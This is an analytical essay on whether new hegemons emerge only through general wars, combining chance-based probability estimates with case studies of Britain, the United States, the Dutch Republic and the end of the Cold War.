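Fortmann and Haglund (2014), in *Of ghosts and other spectres*, make a related complaint, comparing theories of power transition to a tap that delivers conflict whichever way one turns it. If the rising state attacks, the explanation is that it wanted the leader's place; if the leader attacks, the explanation is that it wanted to stop the other state's rise. Either explanation may be true of a particular war, but unless a theory that allows both also predicts when neither state will attack, no war could count as evidence against it.

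### Wars and new hegemons together

The table below uses Levy's list of wars because that list includes wars that produced no hegemon. It uses Gilpin's definition of a hegemon, under which Britain became one after 1815 and the United States after 1945.

| | New hegemon | No new hegemon |
|---|---|---|
| **General war** | 2: the wars of 1792–1815 (Britain) and the Second World War (United States) | 5: the Nine Years' War, the Spanish Succession, the Austrian Succession, the Seven Years' War and the First World War |
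| **No general war** | 0, or 1 if the United States became a new hegemon only in 1991 | Most of the period, including 1764–91, 1816–1913 and the years since 1945 |

The claim that no new hegemon has emerged without a major war depends only on the bottom-left cell, which is empty unless 1991 belongs there. The top row concerns a different claim, that general wars produce new hegemons. That claim has weak support, because five of the seven wars produced none. Modelski's dates give the same totals. He dates Britain's rise to 1713, which moves the War of the Spanish Succession into the left-hand column. The wars of 1792–1815 move out of it because Britain had already led once.

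Few cases would fall in the bottom-left cell anyway, because Gilpin defines a hegemon as a state that sets the international rules, and governments tend to rewrite those rules after large wars.

The bottom-right cell has no obvious number, because a peaceful century could count as one case or ten. We can avoid this problem by counting years instead. Between 1688 and 1815, one of Levy's general wars was under way for about 61 years out of 127, or 48 per cent. A hegemon that emerged on a random date in that period would have had almost an even chance of emerging during a general war. Since 1815, general wars have been under way for only about ten years out of 211.

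### How often a war would turn up by chance

If general wars broke out at random, regardless of which states were rising, some would still happen during hegemonic transitions. Levy's ten wars in 480 years come to about two a century, and the seven since 1688 give almost exactly the same rate. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, writes more loosely that general wars have occurred "at least once or twice a century since 1500".

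Two wars a century means a chance of about 2 per cent that one will begin in any given year. If r is that yearly chance and n is the length of a transition in years, then:

Chance of at least one war = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If the chance of a major war is 2 per cent a year, the chance that a 30-year transition includes at least one is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 per cent. For a 50-year transition it is about 64 per cent. Multiplying the chances for each transition gives the chance that all of them include a war, which is about 9 per cent for three 30-year transitions and about 26 per cent for three 50-year transitions.

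The rate was higher in the eighteenth century. Four of Levy's general wars began between 1701 and 1800. If "major war" means any war with great powers on both sides, Levy's data include ten that began between 1700 and 1799, although one, the War of the Bavarian Succession, killed only a few hundred soldiers.

| Wars per century | Length of transition | One transition | Two in a row | Three in a row |
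|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (general wars since 1688) | 30 years | 45% | 21% | 9% |
| 2 | 50 years | 64% | 40% | 26% |
| 4 (general wars, eighteenth century) | 30 years | 71% | 50% | 35% |
| 4 | 50 years | 87% | 76% | 66% |
| 10 (all great-power wars, eighteenth century) | 30 years | 96% | 92% | 88% |
| 10 | 50 years | 99% | 99% | 98% |

The column for two in a row is the most relevant, because there have been two new hegemons since 1688. At the lowest rate, chance alone would produce the observed pattern between 21 and 40 per cent of the time. Researchers usually reject chance as an explanation only when the figure is below 5 per cent, and no figure in the table is that low. Under the loosest definition of "major war", it would have been surprising for a hegemon to emerge in the eighteenth century without one.

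These figures probably understate the role of chance, because they include only wars that begin during the transition. A war already under way when the transition starts would also seem to confirm the claim. Levy's general wars lasted about ten years on average, so including wars already under way raises the range for two transitions to between 31 and 49 per cent.

The length of the transition matters at least as much. By Angus Maddison's estimates, the United States overtook Britain in GDP around 1872, but it did not do so in naval strength until 1941. Over those 69 years, even the rate of two wars a century gives about a 75 per cent chance of at least one. Choosing the date of a transition after seeing when the wars happened makes a match even more likely.

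The calculation assumes that the risk is the same every year, whatever happened the year before, and that one transition's result does not affect the next. The constant risk is doubtful, because five of the seven general wars began before 1815 and only two have begun since. (Whether the risk fell after 1945 is a separate dispute.) But assuming a constant risk changes the result little, since rates of four wars a century for Britain and one for the United States give 18 per cent for two 30-year transitions and 34 per cent for two 50-year ones.

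The evidence on whether wars affect the timing of later wars is mixed. Levy and Clifton Morgan tested the idea that a great-power war leaves states too weary to fight another soon, and *The War/Hegemony Debate 2* reports that they found no support for it. But Goldstein sees peaks in the severity of great-power wars about every fifty years from around 1600 to 1918. If he is right, nearly every 50-year transition would include a peak, which would make the overlap between wars and transitions even less impressive. The Second World War came too early for his pattern, and Gilpin rejected the idea of regular cycles.

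The overlap is weak evidence by itself, though this doesn't show that it was a coincidence. A historian who can trace how a particular war ruined one state and enriched another has evidence that the calculation leaves out, so two well-documented cases can be convincing even when the overlap alone is not.

### What two or three cases can establish

The other way to use the record is to ask how likely the next hegemonic transition is to involve a general war. Suppose that the underlying probability could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent and that, before looking at the cases, every value seems equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform prior. After s wars in n transitions, the best estimate for the next one is:

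(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Three wars in three transitions therefore give an estimate of 4 ÷ 5, or 80 per cent, and two in two give 75 per cent. The range around these estimates is very wide. With three out of three, there is a 95 per cent chance that the true probability is above 47 per cent, so it could still be close to 50 per cent. For two out of two, that lower bound is 37 per cent. The standard calculation without a prior gives lower bounds of 37 per cent for three cases and 22 per cent for two.

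Finding three cases since 1688 requires a somewhat generous count. Modelski's list counts Britain twice, and Wallerstein's includes the Dutch, who rose before 1688. Changing how a single case is classified also has a large effect. If 1991 counts as a third transition, and a peaceful one, the record becomes two wars in three transitions. The estimate then drops from 75 to 60 per cent, and the lower bound from 37 to 25 per cent. A larger sample requires a looser definition of a case, as in Graham Allison's collection of rising and ruling powers.

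Each transition helped to set up the next, but the formula treats them as independent events with the same odds. Modelski noted that after nearly every global war the winning coalition broke up, and one of its members became the next challenger. Rasler and Thompson found that the winners had borrowed heavily and cheaply to pay for the fighting, and that the permanent debts later weakened their position.

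The cases are also not fully independent. Britain fought France in 1688 and again in 1792, with many of the same allies and over some of the same territory, so Modelski's two British cycles are closer to one long case than to two separate ones. Every transition on these lists took place in a system centred on Europe, before rival states could attack each other's homelands with nuclear weapons. The cases therefore provide less evidence than their number suggests, and the true lower bounds are below the ones given above by an amount that nobody can calculate.

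Wallerstein extended the pattern, which he drew from three hegemonies and three thirty-year wars, to a new case. As Gürcan describes, he expected a new contest for leadership to begin in the early 2000s and Japan to eventually win it, probably after another long conflict. Japan's influence has since faded, and the main challenger to the United States is China.

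## Whether war made Britain and the United States hegemons

We can better judge whether war made Britain and the United States hegemons by looking at what the wars cost, who paid, and what each country had afterwards that it had lacked before. Dates alone cannot show whether war was the cause.

### Three accounts of the link

People who cite the pattern usually mean that a rising challenger causes a war by trying to take the leader's place. But a war could also start for other reasons and make one state the leader by ruining the others. Or economic growth could cause both the war and the change of leader, by making some states strong enough to lead and bringing them into conflict over trade, colonies and security.

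| Account | Who fights whom | Who leads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge | The rising state fights the leading one | Whichever of the two wins |
| Exhaustion | Any of the great powers, for any reason | The state that loses least, probably one that joined late or fought away from home |
| Growth | States whose expanding trade and industry have made them rivals | The state whose economy was pulling ahead, with or without the war |

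Reverse causation makes these accounts hard to tell apart. Rich states with good credit tend to win long wars, so a state that leads after a war may have won because it was already the strongest.

Koyama, Rahman and Sng (2017), in *Sea Power*, model the growth account as a simple game between two naval powers. Each state decides how much to spend on its fleet, given the cost of ships and the value of seaborne trade. The larger fleet wins more than its proportional share of the prize, because ships on the open sea have nowhere to shelter. A common formula for a state's share in such contests is xᵐ ÷ (xᵐ + yᵐ), where x is the size of its fleet, y is the size of its rival's, and m is how much size matters. A state with 60 per cent of the ships wins 60 per cent of the prize if m is 1, but 69 per cent if m is 2.

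The model predicts that one navy will usually be well ahead. When ships become more powerful and expensive, rivals' spending converges, and they may fight a war that leaves one navy dominant. Preliminary results for 1886–1913 suggest that growing trade contributed to naval arms races. Because the data stop a year before the First World War, they cannot show whether the races caused it or decided who led afterwards.

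### How Britain paid for its navy

In 1689 France had more large warships than England. By 1815 Britain had about twice as many as France and Spain together. Paul Kennedy (1987), in *Finance, Geography, and the Winning of Wars, 1660–1815*, a chapter of *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers*, gives the number of ships of the line:

| Year | Britain | France | Spain | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
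| 1689 | 100 | 120 | – | 66 |
| 1739 | 124 | 50 | 34 | 49 |
| 1779 | 90 | 63 | 48 | 20 |
| 1790 | 195 | 81 | 72 | 44 |
| 1815 | 214 | 80 | 25 | – |

Such counts depend on whether they include ships laid up in harbour, but tonnage shows a similar pattern. Glete (1992), in *XVIII Congresso Internazionale di Storia Militare*, found that by 1720 Britain had about half the combined strength of the five navies he compared, and the Dutch more than a fifth.

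The historian John Brewer explained this growth in *The Sinews of Power* (1989). He described eighteenth-century Britain as a "fiscal-military state", one that organised much of its government around raising money for war. Brewer put war's share of public revenue at between half and three-quarters, according to The New York Review of Books.

*Fiscal and Financial Preconditions for the Rise of British Naval Hegemony 1485-1815* (O'Brien 2005) shows how much government debt and taxation grew. The Crown owed about £2 million under James II, and by 1819 the national debt was £834 million, or 2.5 times the national income. Before 1689, governments normally took 2–3 per cent of national income in taxes in peacetime and 5–6 per cent in wartime. After William III's first war with France, they took 8–10 per cent in peacetime and a still higher share in wartime.

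Borrowing made these wars affordable. Parliament approved loans and set aside the receipts from particular taxes, often on everyday goods such as beer and candles, to pay the interest. Investors trusted the arrangement, so the government could equip its forces at once and spread the cost over decades. *Political Transformations and Public Finances* lists seven wars between 1688 and 1815 in which the English deficit rose. The deficit fell after each war, but the debt remained, so taxes never returned to their old level.

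O'Brien estimates that loans supplied up to 80 per cent of the extra money for these wars. Kennedy's figures are lower because they are shares of all government spending, including what the government would have spent in peacetime. They show loans covering about a third of spending in the war years, and 27 per cent in 1793–1815. The last of these wars also relied more heavily on taxes, including Britain's first income tax.

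France had about three times as many people as Britain but borrowed on worse terms. Kennedy writes that the two governments owed similar amounts in the 1780s, but that France paid nearly twice as much interest. The American War of Independence exhausted both countries. *French Wars III, 1783–1815* (2019) describes how British finances recovered faster, while the French navy suffered from the crisis that led to the Revolution.

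That war also suggests that good credit was not enough by itself, since Britain had the same taxes and lenders as before and still lost. France had no major enemy on the continent this time, so it could spend more on its fleet. In 1779 the French and Spanish together had 111 ships of the line against Britain's 90. In most of the other wars France had to pay for large armies as well, so British naval supremacy depended partly on other powers fighting France on land.

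The British tax system predated the wars against France. O'Brien traces it to the English Civil War of the 1640s and the years after the monarchy returned in 1660. The Crown took over the collection of customs from private contractors in 1671, and of excises (taxes on goods sold at home) in 1683. But before 1689 the government had used only a small part of its capacity to tax. Taxes and debt jumped during the wars against France and remained higher in peacetime, which is fairly strong evidence that war caused the increase.

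### Whether trade and industry mattered more

A larger state is not necessarily a hegemon, and some historians put economic growth first. Kennedy argued in an earlier book, according to Koyama and colleagues, that the British navy grew because overseas trade expanded, and that its later supremacy rested on the Industrial Revolution.

O'Brien concludes that British economic growth owed more to the state and its navy than the other way round. Between 1670 and 1810, tax revenue rose sixteenfold in real terms, while national output only tripled. The government was therefore taking more than five times as large a share of output, so higher taxation explains more of the increase in revenue than growth does. These figures do not show whether the navy made the economy grow, so they do not establish his conclusion.

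New tax data suggest that trade and naval power supported each other, because the navy protected commerce that helped to pay for it. Historians had usually treated the excise as a tax on British products. Dal Bó, Hutková and colleagues (2025) went through the accounts one commodity at a time in *Dissecting the Sinews of Power* and found that the excise also fell on imports such as tea, tobacco and foreign spirits. Traded goods provided about 40 per cent of indirect taxes in the early eighteenth century and more than half around 1800, whereas older figures had implied a fall to about 30 per cent. By 1818, goods such as tea, sugar, tobacco and coffee, which often came through the empire, provided at least half of the revenue from trade.

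Skill may have mattered less than money. O'Brien and Duran (2010), in *Total Factor Productivity for the Royal Navy from Victory at Texal (1653)*, doubt that British crews and admirals were much more efficient than their rivals, although they admit that nobody has measured this properly. By their figures, English shipping, counting merchant vessels and warships, grew from 700,000 tons in 1775 to 1.86 million in 1800, while Dutch shipping fell from 397,000 tons in 1775 to 131,000 in 1825. War was a large part of the reason for the Dutch decline, because Britain seized Dutch ships and colonies after France occupied the Netherlands in 1795.

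The wars of 1792–1815 made Britain poorer than it would otherwise have been, but they hurt its rivals more. O'Rourke's *The Worldwide Economic Impact of the Revolutionary and Napoleonic Wars* uses price changes to estimate yearly losses of 1.7–1.8 per cent in Britain, 3–4 per cent in France and 5–6 per cent in the United States. These figures fit the exhaustion account, in which the new leader only has to lose less than everyone else. But they measure losses from disrupted trade and leave out most of the cost of the fighting.

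Economists often estimate the cost of a war by extending the pre-war trend in output and attributing any shortfall to the war. O'Brien (2011), in *The Contributions of Warfare with Revolutionary and Napoleonic France to the Consolidation*, objects that nobody knows whether the trend would have continued, especially if Napoleon had been free to invade. He lists benefits that this method leaves out, including new techniques in coal and iron and the trade that Britain took from its rivals. Billington and Lane (2023), in *Clause and effect*, present patent evidence that wartime demand influenced the direction of British invention. O'Brien thinks the overall effect on industry was positive but concedes that nobody could ever measure it.

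The timing of Britain's industrial lead is evidence against the view that war made it a hegemon. By Paul Bairoch's estimates, Britain made 4.3 per cent of the world's manufactured goods in 1800 and France 4.2 per cent. The shares were 9.5 and 5.2 per cent in 1830, and 19.9 and 7.9 per cent in 1860. Most of the gap opened after the wars with France ended in 1815. The wars did give Britain command of the sea, however, and a British defeat might have prevented its later industrial lead.

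### Who led after 1815

Paul Schroeder, in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, argues that victory over Napoleon left Britain and Russia dominant, stronger than France, Austria and Prussia and much harder to attack. He calls the result a "dual hegemony", British in western Europe and Russian in the east. When the two worked together, they could settle most disputes. In 1840 they joined Austria and Prussia in defending the Ottoman sultan against his vassal in Egypt. France, which had been left out, prepared for war but then backed down.

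The French archbishop Dominique de Pradt made the same judgement at the time, writing in 1819 that "two colossal powers" had risen over Europe. Forrest and Hicks (2022), in *The Legacy of the Wars for the International System*, report that most recent historians have followed Schroeder's interpretation.

Russia fits two of the three accounts poorly. Growth does not explain its position, because it had nothing like Britain's industry, commerce or credit. Nor had it escaped ruinous damage, since Napoleon had invaded it and occupied Moscow. Russia rose to the top rank through military success. Its army defeated Napoleon and then, as History Today's *What was the Congress of Vienna?* describes, marched into Germany and liberated Berlin.

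Russia's lead did not extend overseas, so Schroeder's argument counts more against calling Britain the master of Europe than against calling it a global hegemon. But it does affect the start date of British hegemony. Britain and France defeated Russia in the Crimean War of 1853–56, and Russian influence in Europe shrank. If Britain led alone only after that, its hegemony came right after a war that Levy leaves off his list of general wars. In *A Note on the Closing of the Path to Future U.S. Hegemony*, the economist Brad DeLong dates British hegemony even later, calling Britain predominant from 1815 but hegemonic only after 1870, when the world economy was more closely connected.

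Schroeder also credits the treaties with much of the long peace after 1815. Britain had come out ahead in 1713 and 1763 as well, but France was soon fighting it again. The Vienna settlement gave the defeated French a place among the great powers and gave every government rights that it wanted to keep. This suggests that victory alone did not secure Britain's lead and that the terms of the peace also mattered.

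### What the world wars changed

The United States had overtaken Britain economically before 1914. The Claremont Review of Books, reviewing Westad's *The Coming Storm*, puts Britain's share of world manufacturing at 23 per cent in 1890 and 13.5 per cent in 1913. Bairoch estimates the American share in 1913 at 32 per cent. But Britain led in naval power. It had 45 battleships in 1914 to Germany's 26, and the American fleet had little more than a third of the British tonnage.

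The next table compares the two countries before and after each war. The debt figures are rounded official totals, the manufacturing shares are Bairoch's, and the ship numbers are the US Navy's count of active vessels, including small ones.

| | Before the First World War | After it | Before the Second World War | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British government debt | £0.65 billion (1914) | £7.4 billion (1919) | £8 billion (1939) | £24 billion (1946) |
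| Debt compared with national income | About 25% | About 130% | About 140% | About 250% |
| British share of world manufacturing | 14% (1913) | 10% (1928) | 11% (1938) | 8% (1953) |
| American share of world manufacturing | 32% (1913) | 39% (1928) | 31% (1938) | 45% (1953) |
| Active US Navy ships | 342 (April 1917) | 774 (November 1918) | 394 (1939) | 6,768 (August 1945) |

The First World War did the most to change the financial relationship between the two countries. American exports boomed as the warring states bought food, weapons and other goods. Saylor Academy's *Reluctant Leader of the World and Ideological Challenges to American Capitalism* notes that the United States at first supplied both sides. Britain and France soon bought far more than their enemies, paying partly with American loans. The United States had owed foreigners more than they owed it in 1914, but by 1919 it was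 a net creditor.

In *The Deluge* (2014), the historian Adam Tooze treats the First World War as the point when world power passed from Britain to the United States. American output overtook that of the entire British Empire around 1916, and the Allies could not have kept fighting as they did without American credit. At the Washington conference of 1921–22, Britain agreed by treaty to equality with the United States in battleships, after decades of trying to match any two rivals combined.

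In Tooze's account, the United States withdrew less completely after 1918 than is usually thought. It refused to join the League of Nations, but other governments still had to plan around its money and potential strength. Tooze writes that Hitler and Trotsky saw the same new order as Churchill did and feared it would leave their movements with no future. On this view, American power helped provoke the next war before the United States had agreed to lead.

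Yet the economic gains of the First World War did not last. The American share of world manufacturing was slightly lower in 1938 than in 1913, because the Depression hit the United States especially hard while production grew quickly in the Soviet Union and Japan. The navy had also shrunk. In 1938, there was little reason to expect from these figures that the United States would soon become a hegemon.

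The Second World War had a much larger effect. American factories expanded while bombing and invasion wrecked those in Germany, Japan and much of the Soviet Union. Kennedy's *Victory at Sea*, which he discusses in ChinaTalk's *Paul Kennedy on Great Powers*, describes how the American navy went from being one of several strong fleets in the mid-1930s to having no serious competitor by the end of the war.

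Debt was the most visible sign of Britain's decline, but it cannot fully explain it. The debt was about 2.5 times national income in 1946, almost exactly the same as in 1819, when Britain was becoming a hegemon. *UK debt in perspective* finds that the debt exceeded a year's national income for more than three-quarters of the period from the mid-eighteenth century until well after the Second World War.

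After the Napoleonic Wars, the British government owed its debt mostly to its own citizens. By the end of the Second World War, it owed large sums abroad and needed a new American loan to pay for imports. Britain's economy was also far behind that of the United States in 1946, whereas in 1819 it had been about to pull ahead of every other industrial economy.

### Whether the United States would have led anyway

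Kennedy argues that the relative strength of the great powers depends in the long run on how fast their economies grow, and that the side with more productive resources tends to win long wars. He applies the same reasoning to Britain in *The sea and seapower within the international system* (2017), where he writes that industrialisation strengthened British sea power only briefly because it soon produced rival navies. Tooze puts more weight on the First World War itself, which turned American wealth into power over other governments.

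The output figures mostly support Kennedy. Maddison estimates that the American share of world GDP rose from about 9 per cent in 1870 to 19 per cent in 1913 and 27 per cent in 1950. It grew by ten percentage points in the first 43 years, when Britain was at peace with the other leading economies, and at almost the same pace in the next 37, which included both world wars, gaining eight points. By 1973 the share had fallen back to 22 per cent as Europe and Japan recovered.

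Manufacturing followed a similar course. The United States made 45 per cent of the world's manufactured goods in 1953 but only about 32 per cent in 1980, the same as in 1913. Its normal share for most of the century was about a third, and the wars lifted it well above that for a decade or two. These comparisons may understate the wars' effect, because American growth might have slowed after 1913 anyway once the country had finished settling its territory, and a peaceful Europe would have grown faster.

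The United States would almost certainly have had the world's largest economy without either world war, but it is less certain that it would have led the other powers. Congress had little reason to pay for a navy larger than Britain's or for troops in Europe and Asia while other states maintained the balance of power there. Without the wars, Germany would probably have been the strongest state in Europe, Japan would have kept its fleet, and Britain would have had longer to manage its decline. The United States might have been the largest of five or six great powers for several decades without becoming a hegemon.

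American officials had also learned from the failure of the 1919 settlement, and during the Second World War they planned institutions that the United States would join. Economic growth can explain why they had the resources to do this, but it is harder to see what besides the war would have persuaded them to do it in the 1940s.

### The states that gained most

In both periods the strongest state on the European continent tried to dominate it and failed. Burk, in *At war with the French*, writes that Louis XIV and Napoleon each made France the most powerful country on the continent, and Germany was in a similar position in 1914 and 1940. Coalitions defeated both countries. Britain gained most from the defeat of France, and the United States from the defeat of Germany and Japan. Neither of these two overseas states had started the struggle.

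The phrase "had not started" needs some qualification for Britain. France declared war on Britain in 1793, but Britain declared war on France in 1803, after a year of peace. The phrase fits the United States better. It entered the First World War almost three years after the fighting began, and the Second after more than two years, when Japan attacked it.

The challenge account fits Britain and France best, if one accepts that France was the leading state in 1688. France had the most large warships in 1689, and a rising Britain fought it repeatedly and eventually took first place. But Britain was clearly ahead at sea by 1793, so the account must either treat France as the challenger in the later wars or judge those wars by land power alone.

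The roles are clearer in 1914. Germany was the rising power and Britain the established one, and they did fight, though their rivalry was only one cause of the war. German leaders were at least as worried about Russia. Britain won both world wars but still lost its lead to the United States, an ally that had already overtaken it economically. A theory in which the challenger and the hegemon fight for first place gives no obvious reason to expect that outcome.

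Exhaustion explains the American case better, and also why the United States was so far ahead in 1945, but it cannot be a general rule. The Soviet Union lost about 27 million people in the Second World War, more than any other country, and still emerged as the second most powerful state. Like Russia in 1815, it had a large population, a huge territory and an army in the middle of Europe. By the exhaustion account, the United States should also have taken over leadership in 1918, because it had suffered far less than any other major participant in the First World War, but it did not.

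## Cases in which leadership changed without war between the two powers

The United States replaced Britain as the leading power without fighting it, and Britain had earlier replaced the Dutch Republic while the two were allies. In 1991 the Soviet Union collapsed without a general war, leaving the United States without a rival. A strict reading of the claim requires a war between the old leader and the new one, while a looser reading counts any general war during the transition. The verdicts below do not use Mearsheimer's definition of a hegemon, because no state has ever met it.

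### The Dutch Republic and England

England and the Dutch Republic fought three wars between 1652 and 1674, mainly over trade and shipping. An English law of 1651 had shut Dutch ships out of much of England's import trade. In 1667 the Dutch sailed up the Medway, burned several English warships at anchor and towed away the flagship, but England kept New York, which it had captured three years earlier. In 1672 England joined France in attacking the Republic. The French army overran much of the country, while the Dutch fleet prevented an English landing. England made peace in 1674, when Parliament refused to pay for more fighting.

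In 1688 William III crossed to England with more than 400 ships and at least 14,000 soldiers. He sought and obtained English money and warships for the coming war with Louis XIV. England and the Dutch Republic agreed in 1689 that England would supply five warships for every three Dutch ones and that an English admiral would command the combined fleet.

Financial leadership shifted more slowly. Dutch investors bought shares in the Bank of England, founded in 1694, and held more of Britain's debt than any other foreigners. But Amsterdam remained Europe's main source of foreign loans until the 1780s, so London took most of a century to replace it.

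On Thompson's naval figures, England overtook the Dutch in 1676, two years after the end of the third war between them. A count that starts in 1650 would include all three wars, but starting in 1688 leaves them out and makes the succession look peaceful. The two countries did not fight each other again until 1780, and Britain pulled far ahead in those years. Their joint struggle against France was also a general war, and it strained the smaller Dutch economy more than the English one.

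The war of 1780–84 came too late to decide which of the two powers led, because Britain had already been the stronger for generations. When it began, the Dutch fleet was less than a quarter the size of Britain's. Britain declared war partly to stop Dutch merchants from supplying France and the American rebels. The Dutch lost much of their shipping, and Amsterdam's credit never fully recovered.

This case is not an exception to the looser reading under any definition. It is an exception to the strict reading only if naval strength is enough to make a country a hegemon and wars before 1688 don't count. Wallerstein dates the end of Dutch hegemony to about 1672, the year the third Anglo-Dutch war began, and the start of Britain's to 1815. Gilpin and O'Brien count neither country as a hegemon at the time, and neither was ever free of military rivals. The Dutch also fail Organski's test of size.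 Steve Chan's *So What About a Power Shift?* (2014) compares the Dutch and the English to gazelles that ran circles around elephants, because both reached the top of the world economy while much larger neighbours did not.

### Britain and the United States

Britain gave way to the United States in a series of disputes over sixty years.

| Date | Dispute | What Britain accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1895–96 | Venezuela's border with British Guiana | Arbitration, on American insistence |
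| 1901 | A canal across Central America | The Hay–Pauncefote Treaty, which let the United States build and control one alone. A treaty of 1850 had ruled this out |
| 1903 | The border between Alaska and Canada | A ruling mostly in favour of the United States. The British judge voted with three Americans against two Canadians |
| 1922 | The size of battle fleets | Equality with the United States under the Washington Naval Treaty |
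| 1917–46 | Paying for two world wars | Over $4 billion in American loans in the first war, American supplies in the second, and a loan of $3.75 billion in 1946 on American terms |
| 1956 | The Suez Canal | Withdrawal from Egypt, after Washington blocked emergency credit for the pound |

Kori Schake told Nelson in *Bow to the Hegemon* that the Venezuelan dispute brought Britain and the United States closest to war. Venezuela had hired an American lobbyist, who wrote newspaper articles accusing President Grover Cleveland of neglecting the Monroe Doctrine, the American policy against European expansion in the western hemisphere. Cleveland's secretary of state then sent London a 12,000-word note asserting that American law was supreme on the continent. When the British government dismissed it, Cleveland turned to Congress, which voted unanimously to fund a commission that would draw Venezuela's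 border itself, with the implied threat that the United States would enforce the result.

Britain had the largest navy in the world, and the American squadron in the Caribbean had six ships. Yet within months Lord Salisbury, the prime minister, was endorsing the Monroe Doctrine to cheers in Parliament. Britain lost little land, because the arbitrators awarded it most of the disputed territory in 1899, but it had conceded the right of the United States to intervene in a quarrel between Britain and a South American state.

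The peaceful transition from Britain to the United States matters greatly to critics of the claim that hegemonic transitions lead to war. Schake defines a hegemon as a state that sets the rules and enforces them, according to Purdue's (2018) review of her book *Safe Passage*. By that standard, Britain was starting to hand over part of its position while it was still much stronger at sea. RAND's *Book Review* (2018) calls the peaceful change "one of the happier aberrations of geopolitics".

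#### Why Britain gave way

Schake attributes the peaceful transition to a growing sense of sameness. Americans defined themselves against Britain for most of the nineteenth century, and British leaders saw American democracy as mob rule. By the 1890s Britain had given many more men the vote, and Americans had learned to think like an empire by conquering the West. The two countries now resembled each other more than either resembled any other country. Schake credits public opinion for the peaceful outcome of the Venezuelan crisis, citing a newspaper campaign in the United States and an open letter in which about 350 members of Parliament called for arbitration.

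Aaron Friedberg's *The Weary Titan* (1988) puts more weight on British retrenchment. Between 1895 and 1905, officials slowly accepted that Britain could not be the strongest power everywhere at once. The navy had to choose where to concentrate, and the western hemisphere was the easiest place to leave. Lynch and Hoffman describe the same calculation. The Admiralty saw that the United States could afford a fleet that Britain would never match. Britain also had no strong ally in the Americas, and Germany was building a fleet much closer to home.

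Charles Kupchan, in *How Enemies Become Friends* (2010), combines the two explanations in a sequence. A state with too many enemies makes a concession to one of them. If the other side responds with restraint, the two begin to trust each other. Contacts between their societies then deepen, and eventually each side comes to describe the other as a friend. He thinks that strategic need starts this process and that similar cultures and social systems help it along.

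Distance made the first concession less risky for Britain. The United States could threaten Canada but not the British Isles, whereas a German fleet in the North Sea could threaten Britain itself.

Schake objects that British leaders had always worried about the cost of their position, even at the height of their power, so weariness cannot explain why they gave way when they did. This is a fair criticism of explanations based on the leaders' mood, but it doesn't affect the argument from the naval balance, which had changed by 1900.

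Every explanation has some difficulty with the timing. Germany passed its first big naval law in 1898, so the German fleet cannot explain the concession over Venezuela, though it explains those of 1901 and 1903 much better. The Kaiser had, however, already turned British anger towards Germany in January 1896 by congratulating the Boers on defeating a British raid. Shared language and ancestry had not prevented war in 1812, and Britain prepared to fight in the Oregon dispute of 1845–46. The Henry Jackson Society's *Event Transcript* (2018) records Schake's account of how President James Polk backed down when British troops began to move west and a fleet began to gather.

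Britain's agreements with other powers weaken the case that culture alone explains its accommodation of the United States. Britain made an alliance with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907, although it had little in common with Japan and even less with the Tsar's government. The need to reduce its commitments in the face of a German threat explains all of these agreements better than a sense of sameness does. Culture probably did more to sustain the friendship with the United States. In 1922, when the German fleet no longer existed, Britain let the Japanese alliance lapse, largely to satisfy the United States.

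#### Whether the world wars did the work

The concessions of 1895–1903 all concerned the Americas, and they made the United States a regional leader. The strongest objection to this case is that Britain's lead elsewhere ended only after two general wars. Schake's evidence partly supports this objection. She says that during the First World War British officials studied whether President Woodrow Wilson could force Britain to give in, and concluded that he could if he wanted to. She treats the Washington treaty as the first result the United States imposed on Britain against its will.

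One member of her audience disputed this, arguing that Britain knew the old order could not last and wanted a new arrangement. Schake answered that the Americans had threatened to win any arms race, and that Britain alone obtained no special exemption. Her second point is wrong, because the treaty let Britain build two new battleships during a general pause in construction. Both sides are probably partly right. Britain wanted to avoid a race because the war had left it too poor to win one.

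Providence also argues that American ideas of order began to prevail over British ones in 1922 and that the Second World War completed the change. The American loan of 1946 required Britain to let foreigners exchange their pounds for dollars within a year. Britain tried this in July 1947 and gave up after about five weeks. During the Suez crisis of 1956, Washington again took advantage of Britain's need for dollars, and the International Monetary Fund made about $1.3 billion available once Britain had agreed to withdraw.

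The shift from British to American hegemony is a clear exception to the strict reading by Gilpin's definition, by naval strength and by Wallerstein's three economic leads, because the two powers were allies when it took place. It is not an exception to the looser reading by any of those three measures, since all of them date American hegemony to the Second World War or its end. It contradicts the looser reading only if the hegemon is defined as the larger economy, because the United States passed Britain in GDP somewhere between 1850 and the early 1870s, when no general war was under way. O'Brien argues that Britain was never a hegemon, so in his view the United States did not succeed it as one.

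Schake still thinks the next hegemonic transition will probably be violent, because China and the United States lack the similarity that she thinks kept the peace between Britain and the United States. She admits that a statistician could conclude nothing from one case. The strategic explanation isn't much more reassuring about China, since China and the United States have no common enemy as threatening as Germany was to Britain. But it suggests that a leading state can give way to a country with a very different political system if it has a strong enough reason.

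### The end of the Cold War

In 1989 the communist governments of eastern Europe fell, and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev did not send troops to save them. Germany reunited in October 1990 and stayed in NATO, the American-led military alliance. The Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, though it still had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads and a very large army that had not lost a battle to the Americans. Chan blames mostly internal causes: a decaying economy, an empire that cost too much, and a government its own people no longer thought legitimate. In his view, the United States became the only superpower partly because the Soviet Union had made worse mistakes.

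Fortmann and Haglund think the Cold War is the most relevant precedent for the United States and China. It is the only great-power rivalry of the nuclear age that has clearly ended, and it ended without a war between the two sides. They attribute the absence of war mainly to nuclear weapons.

They also argue that the United States did not become a hegemon in 1991. In their view, the world became unipolar, meaning that no other state or likely alliance could balance American power, but the United States still could not make North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela do what it wanted. If they are right, 1991 is evidence against theories that predict war between rival great powers, but not an exception to a claim about new hegemons. Their standard is very high, though. Victorian Britain could not control the United States or Russia either, and no state would count as a hegemon if every small state had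 to obey it.

The more common reply is that the United States was already the hegemon before 1991, so no new one emerged. The main institutions remained in place. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and NATO all date from the 1940s, and after 1991 they took in new members. Russia joined the first two, and the Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union, eventually joined all three. But American power reached further than before. The United States did nothing to stop Soviet tanks in Hungary in 1956 or Czechoslovakia in 1968, because intervening would have risked a general war. In 1999 it bombed Serbia over Russia's objections.

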